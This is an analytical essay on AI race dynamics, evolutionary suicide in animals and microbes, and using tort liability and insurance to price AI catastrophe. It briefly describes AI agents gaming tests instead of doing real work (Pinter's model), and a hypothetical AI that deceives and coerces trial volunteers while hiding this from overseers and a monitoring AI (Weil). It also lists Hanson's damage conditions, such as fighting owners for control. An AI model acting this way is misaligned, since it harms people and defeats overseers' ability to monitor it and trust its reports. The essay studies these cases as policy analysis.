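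Suppose, with invented values, that the leader pays $10 billion to deploy and has a 90% chance of success, that failure is a disaster costing each player $1,000 billion, and that the follower gains nothing from success. Each player prefers leading to following once the prize is above about $11 billion, but deploying is worthwhile only above about $122 billion. If the prize is $50 billion, both rush to lead because the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion, although neither would lose anything if neither deployed. Doubling the cost of the disaster enlarges this suicide region between the two thresholds, because the upper one rises to about $233 billion while the lower one stays at about $11 billion.

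In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so only an attacker has to fear retaliation. In the AGI race, a player who holds back still suffers any disaster a rival causes.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and just as dangerously. If waiting leads the rival to wait too, both players get zero instead of losing 65. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organization RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says that their model describes the period before a race starts, and his own a race already underway. Which model fits better probably depends on whether each side can check that the other is holding back.

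*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a less extreme result. Each player chooses how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained player sets the risk for everyone. Anyone more careful than that player lowers its own chance of winning without making the world safer, so all players relax their restraint to the same level. The player who most wants to win determines that level. Unlike in Tan's model, fear has some effect, because a player who relaxes further than everyone else also raises the danger to itself.

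Suppose that in Polborn's model winning is worth only a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. If a technological lead gives a moderate advantage, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% with two players and 3% with ten. If even a small lead almost decides the contest, the chance rises to about 42% with two players and 21% with ten. Competition can sustain riskier outcomes than these, but not safer ones. Adding rivals beyond two reduces the danger because taking a small extra risk is less likely to make any one of them the winner. So many competitors may be safer than two, although a single developer would be safer still.

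Tan's main remedy is to make the leader deposit money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The leader would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. The follower pays nothing, so this cost does not cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice D, because the disaster hurts two players, but admits that nobody could deposit that much to cover a global catastrophe. The rule would work better for severe but survivable failures, and even a smaller deposit would discourage some unsafe deployments.

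The required deposit may be smaller than Tan suggests. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system fails, but under his written rule, the leader loses it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit need only be 2(1 − π)D, which is 200 in the example instead of 2,000. A regulator would still have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that nobody has seen. It would also need authority over both players, and no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

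A large deposit might not deter a player who thinks that losing the race means losing everything. Tan therefore also recommends sharing the prize. In the example, the leader would wait as long as society wants only if the follower received about 48% of it. Tan doubts that a warning shot alone would slow the race, since it would only convince players that D is larger. A player who believes its system is safer than its rival's would have even more reason to finish first.

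### Managers who see the danger coming

Managers can read about a danger, calculate how bad it would be and quickly change what their firm does, all before the first loss. Market selection works by changing which firms survive, so it requires losses, although nobody has to understand the danger. If enough managers have foresight, the objection that market punishment comes too late doesn't matter much, because they will not need punishing.

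Prices can also discourage a harmful practice in advance. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents spend some of it on useful work and divert the rest to an unauthorized task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, wages fall and useful AI work becomes more profitable. The agents put some value on profit as well as on test scores, so they shift back toward useful work without any firm having to fail.

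The protection weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. Such a loss would cut profits but leave test scores unchanged, so as it becomes more likely, the agents find useful work less attractive and divert more. With one set of values, the economy can settle at either about 3% or about 87% diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion. But each investor in his model is too small to affect the common risk and treats it as given, so investors may build too much AI capacity. Prices can therefore act in time, but they are least dependable against shared losses, which matter most here.

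To foresee a catastrophe, a manager also needs a correct account of how it would happen. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would not go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn regards this precision as fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as nearly inert. A manager judging an AI system that nobody fully understands has less knowledge to rely on than those physicists did.

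People who understand the danger may still accept it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone choosing between a human lawyer for $10,000 and an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and doesn't want that to happen, but one purchase makes almost no difference, other people will use the system anyway, and the harm may be decades away. A manager deciding whether to delegate can reason the same way, and it would be hard to call any single decision foolish.

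An experiment suggests that competition can outweigh even a large personal risk that people know about. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People in the 90% group chose the unsafe option about as often as those in the 60% group.

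Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need further testing. They also simulated selection among simple strategies. When the risk was highest and selection was fairly strong, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then respond to the opponent. Selection could therefore favour caution where the risk was high and private, even though many participants did not choose that strategy. However, a laboratory game with small payments is very different from running a company, and a chief executive has advisers and more time to think.

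Competition can also discourage firms from acting on foresight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that many leading AI companies are startups with enormous losses, whose managers worry about the firm's survival as well as the AI race. Running out of money next year is a more immediate threat to them than a catastrophe that may never happen.

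In the two-firm example, the careful manager could be right about the danger and still see her firm's share fall from 50% to 30%. Her investors might replace her long before then. Even if she keeps her job, the rival's catastrophe ends her firm too. To protect it, she would need to change what the rival does, such as through an enforceable agreement, a law that covers both firms, or customers who refuse to buy from the careless one.

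## How natural selection can drive a whole population to extinction

Competition between firms can reward a practice that eventually ruins all of them. Biologists have described a similar process in animals and microbes, called evolutionary suicide, in which selection favors traits in individuals that drive a viable population to extinction. Researchers can repeat the collapse of a bacterial population in a few weeks to see what competition does, which they cannot do with a civilization-scale failure.

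Charles Darwin thought natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself", but in 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out that the effect of selection depends on how crowded a species is. Selection makes a rare and scattered species better at coping with its surroundings, he argued, while the members of a dense species also compete with one another (recounted in Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013, *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*). When plants compete for light, for example, one slightly taller than its neighbors gets more sun, so over many generations they all grow tall, and each spends energy on a stem that no longer gives it an advantage.

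Haldane went further in 1939, writing that too much efficiency "may cause a species to destroy its food and starve itself to death" (quoted in Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007, *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*). Biologists only began to model such extinctions in the 1990s.

### Prey that become too timid

Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published the earliest example in 1994, and Vitale and Kisdi explained and extended it in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (2018). Prey animals that spend more time looking for food have more young, but they also meet more predators. A predator needs time to eat and digest each catch. When prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating, so each prey animal is fairly safe.

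The risk to one animal is xβp / (1 + aβhn), where x is the animal's own foraging effort, a is the average effort in the population, n is the number of prey, p is the number of predators, β is their capture rate and h is the time they need for each catch. In an invented example, β, p and h are all 1 and n is 4. If every animal forages at level 1, each runs a risk of 0.2. A single animal that cuts its foraging to 0.5 halves its risk to 0.1. But if they all cut back to 0.5, each runs a risk of about 0.17, because the predators catch less and so more of them are out hunting at any moment. The animals also eat less and have fewer young, so the population shrinks. By the time n has fallen to 1, each animal's risk is about 0.33, which is higher than the 0.2 it ran when they all foraged at level 1.

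Selection stops at a safe level of caution for some parameter values in the model. With other values, the growing danger favors hiding even more, and the population shrinks until it crashes.

Natural selection can drive a prey population to extinction in this way only if the number of predators doesn't depend much on that prey. Matsuda and Abrams assumed a generalist predator with other food. A specialist would starve as its prey became scarce, which would reduce predation, and in their model with a specialist the extinction cannot occur. Vitale and Kisdi added a second prey species and found that extinction can happen indirectly. The first prey species evolves in a way that lets the second invade, and only then can the first evolve to extinction. A biologist who studied only the predator and the first prey species would have had no reason to expect this.

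### A worked example

A simple formula shows how selection can push a population over an edge. Suppose that individuals gain from having more of a selfish trait, such as aggression, than the average member of their population. The average level of the trait, c, is a cost that everyone shares. If n is the size of the population, growth per head is:

(n − 0.2)(1 − n) − c

The factor (1 − n) represents crowding, which slows growth as n approaches 1. The factor (n − 0.2) represents the Allee effect, in which members of a small population may struggle to find mates or defend themselves. An individual with trait level x does better or worse than the average by b(x − c), where b is positive.

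The population stops changing when growth per head is zero, which happens at n = 0.6 ± √(0.16 − c). The larger solution is a stable population size, and a population that falls below the smaller one dies out.

| Shared cost c | Stable population | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Above 0.16 | None; falls to 0 | None |

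Selection raises c at every stage. The shared cost falls equally on everyone, so it does not affect which individuals do better than others, just as the shared disaster did not affect whether Tan's two players preferred to lead or follow. An individual with slightly more of the trait than average has the same advantage at c = 0.16 as at c = 0. But (n − 0.2)(1 − n) is never larger than 0.16, so once c exceeds that value, the population shrinks whatever its size.

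Raising c from 0 to 0.01 shrinks the population by about 1%, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.16 shrinks it by 14%, and any further rise drives it to extinction. The population also becomes less able to recover from a shock well before that point. Suppose a drought kills 60% of its members. At c = 0, the population falls from 1 to 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.2, and it recovers. At c = 0.12, it falls from 0.8 to 0.32, which is below the threshold of 0.4, and it dies out.

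If the cost c rises above 0.16 and the population starts to fall, lowering c back below 0.16 may not save it. Once the population has fallen to 0.3, c would have to drop below 0.07, so reducing it to 0.12 would not be enough. Below a population of 0.2, even reducing c to zero would not prevent extinction.

### Why the collapse is usually sudden

Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen proved in 2001 that, in a wide class of models, evolutionary suicide requires a sudden jump to extinction. In an article for a general scientific audience, Gyllenberg explains that the population keeps to a stable size, which can shift as it evolves, until no stable size above zero exists. It then drops to zero from a fairly high density. He adds that a different mechanism causes extinctions in which a species gradually becomes rarer.

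A selfish trait helps its carriers only when there are others to exploit, which is roughly why selection cannot shrink a population smoothly to zero. Suppose a population were dwindling this way as the trait spread. Near the end, its members would hardly affect each other, so a newcomer with even more of the trait would live almost as if it were alone. A type that cannot sustain itself in an empty world could not spread there either, so selection would stop just short of extinction.

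Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the proof, which assumes that one can calculate how a newcomer would do in an empty world. This assumption fails for some infections, such as sexually transmitted ones, because hosts look for partners even when few are left. The spread of the infection then depends on the fraction of hosts that carry it, and a population of zero has no such fraction. In these models, a pathogen can evolve in a way that makes its hosts, and therefore itself, decline smoothly to zero. It can do this by becoming either deadlier or milder. Carriers of a milder pathogen live longer and infect more hosts, and if the disease makes them less fertile, the population may have too few births to survive.

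The worked example has the same loophole, because the average level of selfishness doesn't fall as the population shrinks. The sudden collapse in the table comes from the Allee effect. Without it, under the simpler growth formula 1 − n − c, the population would decline smoothly from 1 to 0 as c rose from 0 to 1, and selection would still favor more of the trait throughout. A gradual decline therefore gives more warning, but it doesn't mean that selection will stop in time.

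Selection can also drive a population to extinction when it always maximizes some fixed quantity, though biologists used to think such a population was safe. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed this in 2013 with a model in which consumers harvest a resource that cannot renew itself once it becomes too scarce. When the consumers don't compete directly, selection maximizes the intensity of harvesting, s. The consumers break even when the resource is at N = m/(es), where m is their death rate and e is how efficiently they turn food into offspring. Doubling the intensity therefore halves the amount of food on which they can live. The type that harvests most intensely wins because it can survive on an amount that starves the others. Eventually this amount is too small for the resource to renew itself, and both the resource and the consumers die out.

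In this model the population starts to swing between high and low numbers before it collapses, so strong fluctuations are a warning. Parvinen and Dieckmann also give an example of extinction in which one strategy's advantage over another never changes. This suggests that selection by profit would not be safe just because profit is a fairly steady measure of a firm's success.

### Experiments with bacteria and yeast

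When food runs out, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* exchange signals and gather in groups, where some of them turn into hardy spores. Some mutants don't make the signals. They produce few or no spores on their own, but in a mixed group they use other cells' signals and produce proportionally more spores than those cells do. Biologists call the mutants cheaters and the cells that make the signals cooperators.

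In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested what happens when cheaters spread. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a page on the experiment by Velicer's laboratory, they mixed each of three genetically distinct cheaters with cooperators, with cheaters making up 1% of each mixture at the start. The mixtures then went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters coexisted with the cooperators. In other cases the cheaters multiplied until the population crashed, then died out while cooperators survived. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), a later paper on the same species, notes that cheaters have repeatedly spread in laboratory experiments and have sometimes driven whole populations extinct.

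One cheater mutated into a new kind of cooperator, which the laboratory named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperators, and the cheating strain it came from could not exploit it.

These experiments confirm that a rare type can spread because it benefits individually, and then cause the population it depends on to collapse. They show less about how often this happens without human help, since the researchers added the cheaters themselves and kept the populations well mixed. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, instead paired nine natural strains with one another, all of which make spores well on their own. Most mixtures produced fewer spores because the strains harmed each other, and some populations died out completely. These mixtures are closer to nature, though the strains came from distant places and might never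 have met.

Yeast is the best match for the fragile population in the worked example. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew yeast on sucrose. Cooperating cells make an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into simpler sugars, but about 99% of those sugars drift away to other cells, so cheaters that don't make the enzyme can feed on them. The population survived with cheaters in it, settling at about 9% cooperators and a size only about 3% smaller than that of a population without cheaters.

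Sanchez and Gore had been diluting each culture 667-fold every day. They then shocked the populations by diluting them 32,000-fold for one day. All six populations of pure cooperators recovered, but all six mixed populations died out. In another test, a sudden and lasting increase from 667-fold to 1,739-fold dilution killed five of six mixed populations. When they made the same increase in two steps, ten days apart, all six survived.

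Population size would have shown almost no sign of this weakness before the shock. A similar weakness might be hidden in firms that have stopped training people to work without AI, since their output would be normal until a long outage. The experiment doesn't show that firms behave this way, but it is a reason to test directly whether they can recover instead of inferring it from good results.

### Microbes that poison their surroundings

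Microbes can also wipe themselves out without any cheaters. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* on glucose. The bacteria released so much acid that the pH fell from neutral to about 4, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells. Adding a buffer, which limits changes in acidity, saved the population. Moderate amounts of antibiotic, alcohol or salt also saved it by slowing its growth.

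Ratzke and colleagues call this ecological suicide. Unlike evolutionary suicide, it can happen in a single strain, without one type spreading at the expense of another. To see how common it is, they took 119 soil isolates and tested the strains that changed the pH most. About a quarter of the tested strains killed themselves in the same way. Because these strains were chosen as the most likely to do so, the figure doesn't apply to soil bacteria in general. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (2018) adds another example, *Pseudomonas veronii*, which dies after making its surroundings too alkaline.

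The two processes could be connected. A cell that uses glucose quickly may outgrow neighbors that use it more slowly, so selection might have produced the trait that later kills the whole population. Ratzke and colleagues only speculate about this, and their experiments did not test it.

### How thin the evidence from nature is

Evidence for evolutionary suicide outside the laboratory is weak, and Rankin and colleagues treat it as an open question whether it is common in nature. One suggested case is the extinct Irish elk, whose enormous antlers may have helped males compete while making the species less able to survive, but Rankin and colleagues call this "far from certain". Cape honey bees are a better-documented example, though the collapse is of a colony rather than the species. Some workers stop helping and reproduce for themselves, and a colony with too few workers collapses.

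Extinctions caused by natural selection are hard to observe, which partly explains the lack of cases. Biologists cannot watch a population that died out long ago, and climate or disease could usually explain its disappearance just as well. The species alive today are also the ones that have not destroyed themselves. But such extinctions may also really be rare, because several natural mechanisms can prevent them.

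### What prevents such extinctions

Spatial structure protects a population because cheaters in one place cannot immediately exploit cooperators in another. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria whose shared product protects them from a lethal stress. Their paper, *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, reports that a crash caused by cheaters can rescue cooperation when the population is spread out in space, because when few cells are left, some groups happen to contain mostly cooperators and can grow back.

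Kinship works in a similar way. If cells mostly live with close relatives, cheaters tend to end up with other cheaters and have few cooperators to exploit.

Cooperators can also suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024), a review of cooperation in *Myxococcus*, describes an experiment in which constant exploitation led to a new strain that suppresses the cheaters. Cooperators in another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, make cyanide, which the cheaters cannot break down. Infection Control Today's report on the *Myxococcus* experiment compares cheaters to cancer cells and adds that cooperators can also survive by moving away from cheaters.

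Finally, less selfish groups or species can replace more selfish ones. Rankin and colleagues modeled a species whose members waste resources by fighting each other. The species became only slightly less numerous when it lived alone, but it died out when it shared its habitat with a peaceful competitor. In a larger simulation, they measured how much individuals stood to gain from selfishness in the species that survived. The median fell to about half its starting value when each species lived alone, and competition between species roughly halved it again. Competition made the community less selfish by eliminating the more selfish species.

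Laboratory selection between groups works the same way. In *Life cycles fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), researchers divided 120 small cultures of bacteria into 15 populations of eight separate lines. Each line had to complete a life cycle. When one failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. They had to replace about five of the eight lines in each population every generation.

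A population can withstand a failure rate of about 62.5% only because its lines are separate. If each line fails independently, the chance that all eight fail in the same generation is 0.625 to the power of 8, or about 2%. If the lines were connected so that they always failed together, that chance would be 62.5%, and a failure would leave no survivor to copy.

### Rice farmers in Bali

Balinese rice farmers have shared irrigation water since at least the eleventh century through associations called subaks. Upstream farmers could take more than their fair share of the water, but pests give them a reason to share it. If farmers plant at different times, insects and rats can move from field to field all year. When everyone plants and harvests together, the fields lie fallow at the same time and the pests starve. Downstream farmers can only keep to this shared schedule if they have enough water.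 Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, used a simple game to explain how farmers can coordinate this way without central control.

Farmers are still tempted to cheat, since one farmer can take extra water without much effect on the pests. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) describes how subaks fine members for stealing water or missing meetings. In serious cases a subak can cut off a member's water or expel him. Shared rituals at water temples also help keep the group together.

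*Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung et al., 2021) reports a survey of about 25 farmers in each of 20 subaks. Sixteen formed a cooperative cluster, with well-attended meetings and coordinated planting. Two others had problems such as water shortages and canals in poor repair.

The remaining two, Betuas and Selukat, had plenty of water from natural springs. In 2002 people learned that a coastal highway would cross their land, and speculators began buying it. Many farmers later leased back the fields they had sold and became sharecroppers. The heads of both subaks said their subaks were in danger of collapse, and Lansing and colleagues conclude that cooperation in Betuas has already broken down. The cause was an outside change in land ownership, which the rules that had restrained neighbors for centuries could not stop.

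Lansing and colleagues also argue that farmers cooperate better when they see a threat to their shared resources. Their scores support this only weakly. Betuas has by far the highest score for breakdowns in cooperation and a fairly low score for perceived threat, but the seven subaks with any breakdowns had an average threat score of about 43, slightly above the average of about 40 for the 13 with none. The pattern is clearer for what the study calls dominance, meaning departures from expected social behavior, since the three highest scores all came from subaks with low threat. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show whether threats caused cooperation.

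If the argument is right, it is not very encouraging about preventing rare catastrophes. Farmers deal with pests and water shortages every season, so they keep seeing why they need each other, but people have no such experience of a disaster that has never happened.

Brooks and colleagues suggest that coordinated planting spread partly through selection between groups. Such selection is strongest when a practice helps the group more than it harms the individual, when differences between groups are larger than differences within them, and when a group's results determine whether the practice spreads. Subaks that coordinated would have had better harvests, and their neighbors could have copied them. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge relying on hypothetical scenarios, because the historical record has too many gaps to show how the system began.

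### How far firms resemble these populations

Firms and bacteria both succeed by doing better than their competitors, and a harm that falls equally on all competitors doesn't change who wins. So competition doesn't necessarily preserve the competitors. But firms differ from bacteria in important ways, so this doesn't show that competition between firms will destroy them.

Unlike a bacterium, a manager who knew the formula could work out that c is approaching 0.16. Firms can also agree on limits, and governments can pass laws that bind them all. These measures resemble policing among microbes, except that people can adopt them before anyone has suffered. But the measures still depend on somebody knowing the formula, or at least suspecting that a threshold exists.

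The biological models probably understate the danger of delegating control to AI in two respects. In most of them, a selfish trait has to become common before it does serious harm, and the population usually shrinks or grows fragile along the way. Delegation could instead carry a small yearly chance of a very large loss, as in the earlier calculation with two firms, and the economy would then look healthy until the loss occurred. A single firm's system might also be enough to cause it.

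Selection between groups already happens within the economy. Brooks and colleagues give the example of a company whose employees cooperate winning business from one whose employees compete with each other. This competition restrains selfishness within firms because there are many firms, and customers can go elsewhere when one fails. But if nearly all firms adopt the same dangerous practice, competition between them cannot remove it, and selection would have to act between whole societies instead.

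Selection between societies could in principle favor rules that prevent collapse. David Sloan Wilson explains in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that a selfish farmer may do better than his neighbors, but a village that has solved overuse does better than other villages. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Commons Management*, Richerson, Boyd and Paciotti (2002) write that group selection affects culture more strongly than genes, according to models of cultural evolution. People can copy a successful neighbor's institutions but not its genes. A country that kept hospitals and power stations able to run without AI might survive an AI failure that crippled its neighbors, which could then adopt its rules.

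This takes time, and it needs many societies that are separate and remain different. The world has about 200 countries, far more than the eight lines of bacteria. But if most of them run their banks, power grids and hospitals on systems from the same few companies, they are more like the bacterial lines that fail together. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) write that large shared resources that depend on international cooperation are among the hardest to manage, and suggest that institutional diversity may matter as much as biological diversity for long-term survival. Diversity would help with a failure that does not spread across borders.

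Market punishment would not help with a failure that reaches everyone. *Notes from the Greenhouse World* (2009) models a planet whose organisms keep its temperature comfortable. A new variant might benefit from this climate while making it worse for all, and could drive both itself and the older organisms to extinction. This does not happen in the simplest version of the model. If it did, selection between planets could not correct the mistake unless life from another planet took over. The same is true of a civilization that fails everywhere at once.

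## The view that liability and insurance can price catastrophe in advance

Managers have more reason to act on a danger they foresee if their firm will have to pay for the harm. Suppose a company's delivery robots have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs bystanders $1 billion. If the law makes the company pay, it faces expected damages of $20 million a year. An upgrade that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would cut those expected damages by $10 million, so a sensible manager buys it before any robot has hurt anyone.

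Unlike firm-level selection, liability can therefore work before the first loss, and even on a firm with no competitors. It also covers third-party harm.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers lawsuits over harms such as car accidents, defective products and medical malpractice. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

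### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a firm that could cause more harm than its assets can cover, because its owners don't pay for the excess. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a "judgment-proof" firm takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also buys too little liability insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

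In 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball imagined that the AI company Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion, released a model that an attacker used to do $5 trillion of damage (quoted in Baker 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*). Ball has since joined OpenAI to work on its policy for advanced AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. To turn his example into a decision, suppose that a $20 billion precaution would remove a 1% chance of the disaster. These last two figures are invented.

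- Society's expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion.
- The firm's expected loss is at most 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion.

The precaution would leave society $30 billion better off and the firm's owners at least $12 billion worse off. The firm would have to be worth $2 trillion before the precaution paid for itself.

The gap also matters for competition. In the earlier example of two firms, skipping most of the checks added five percentage points to annual growth, which is $40 billion for a firm of this size. An expected bill of $50 billion would cancel that advantage, but an expected loss of $8 billion leaves most of it.

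Ball concluded that firms have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes, but Baker thinks this understates what they have at stake. In his version, the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and a $400 billion loss would bankrupt the company. The company's expected loss is therefore $40 million, while society's is $500 million. But the first safety measures usually do the most good. In Baker's model of diminishing returns, the company would spend about $13 million on safety and society would want it to spend about $35 million, a much smaller gap than the one between their expected losses. Still, the risk that remains after the company's spending is 12.5 times what society would accept.

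Making the law stricter does not give a firm more to lose. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI systems, as for other ultrahazardous activities. Victims could then win without proving carelessness, but the firm in the example would still have at most $800 billion to pay them.

Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a firm cannot pay in full. Suppose testing costs the firm $2 billion and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%, and an outside review costs another $1 billion and cuts it to 0.1%. The review is worth $5 billion to society. Under strict liability, the review reduces the firm's expected losses by only $0.8 billion, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard both measures as reasonable care, a firm that takes both owes nothing even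 if the disaster happens. Skipping the review would save $1 billion but expose the firm to an expected loss of $1.6 billion, so it pays for the review. This works only if courts know the review is reasonable, which is hard to judge when developers are still working out how to make the technology safe.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that a court could not collect full damages after a catastrophe, because the firm would be bankrupt or the legal system might no longer function. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the firm risked, on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

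He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of losses. The court decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The calculation is:

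punitive damages per plaintiff = (chance of catastrophe × average cost) / number of plaintiffs

The risk comes to $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

In Ball's example of a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, the same formula gives $50 billion. A firm worth $800 billion could pay that, so a near miss would cost it the full expected damage. A catastrophe would ruin the firm, but a 1% chance of losing $800 billion is an expected loss of only $8 billion.

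This example leaves out the chance that a near miss happens and ends in a successful lawsuit. If that chance is 10%, a firm facing a $50 billion award expects to pay only $5 billion. To raise the expected payment to $50 billion, the court would have to award $500 billion. If the chance is below 6.25%, the necessary award exceeds $800 billion and the firm is judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

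The economist Robin Hanson made a related proposal in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that people lose control of it.) Hanson wanted strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages that rise with the number of danger signs in a case:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm done, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with F above 1, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions are that the AI system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

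In Weil's clinical trial, H is $10 million. At least three conditions apply, because the system acted as an agent, deceived people and escaped its owners' monitoring. If M is $10 million and F is 5, the damages are $20 million × 5³, or $2.5 billion, which is close to Weil's figure. If the jury decides that a fourth condition, a wide range of tasks, also contributed, the damages rise to $12.5 billion.

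Hanson's formula spares the jury from estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but lawmakers have to make a similar guess when they choose F. The formula also makes damages easier for a company to predict, provided that people can agree on what counts as a condition. An ordinary accident that meets none of the conditions would cost the firm only M + H, or $20 million in this case, so the heavy penalties would apply to the most worrying failures.

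### Guesswork and hidden incidents

A jury has no obvious way to tell a 0.02% chance of catastrophe from a 2% chance, yet the total award in the clinical trial would be $200 million at the lower probability and $20 billion at the higher one. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of it, even if nobody states the number. A jury would also know more than a regulator deciding in advance, because it would have seen how a particular system failed, and both sides could call experts.

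This is a fair answer to someone who thinks regulators escape the problem. But a regulator can require a safety test without deciding whether the chance of disaster is 0.02% or 2%, whereas a small difference in the jury's estimate could change the award by billions of dollars. Companies would find it hard to plan for such awards, but even a rough threat of a very large bill might make them more careful than no threat would.

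US law is another obstacle. Weil notes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not override the constitutional limit.

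A more serious problem is that firms might prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Suppose the company in the clinical trial can spend $5 million on a filter that stops its system from lying to volunteers, or $500 million on finding out why the system lies. Either would prevent the lawsuit, and the filter is far cheaper, but it leaves the 0.2% chance of a catastrophe unchanged and removes the near miss that would have revealed the danger.

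Weil recognizes this possibility too. A court could reduce the problem by awarding punitive damages only when the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That would avoid rewarding the filter, but it would also weaken the penalty and require the court to know a great deal about how the system works.

### Making rival firms pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that when a leading AI company cannot pay for all the harm it has caused, the others should cover the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its own riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman bases the scheme on the state funds through which US insurers cover claims against a failed insurer.

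Suppose the firm in Ball's example has four rivals worth $500 billion each. After a $5 trillion catastrophe, the firm pays $800 billion and its rivals pay $2 trillion, leaving $2.2 trillion of the victims' losses uncompensated. But the rivals' liability raises the industry's expected loss from $8 billion to $28 billion, more than the precaution's $20 billion cost. The firm would still refuse to buy the precaution alone, because its own expected loss remains $8 billion. Its rivals' expected loss is $20 billion, so together they could afford to pay the other $12 billion of the precaution's cost, or they could press the firm to change.

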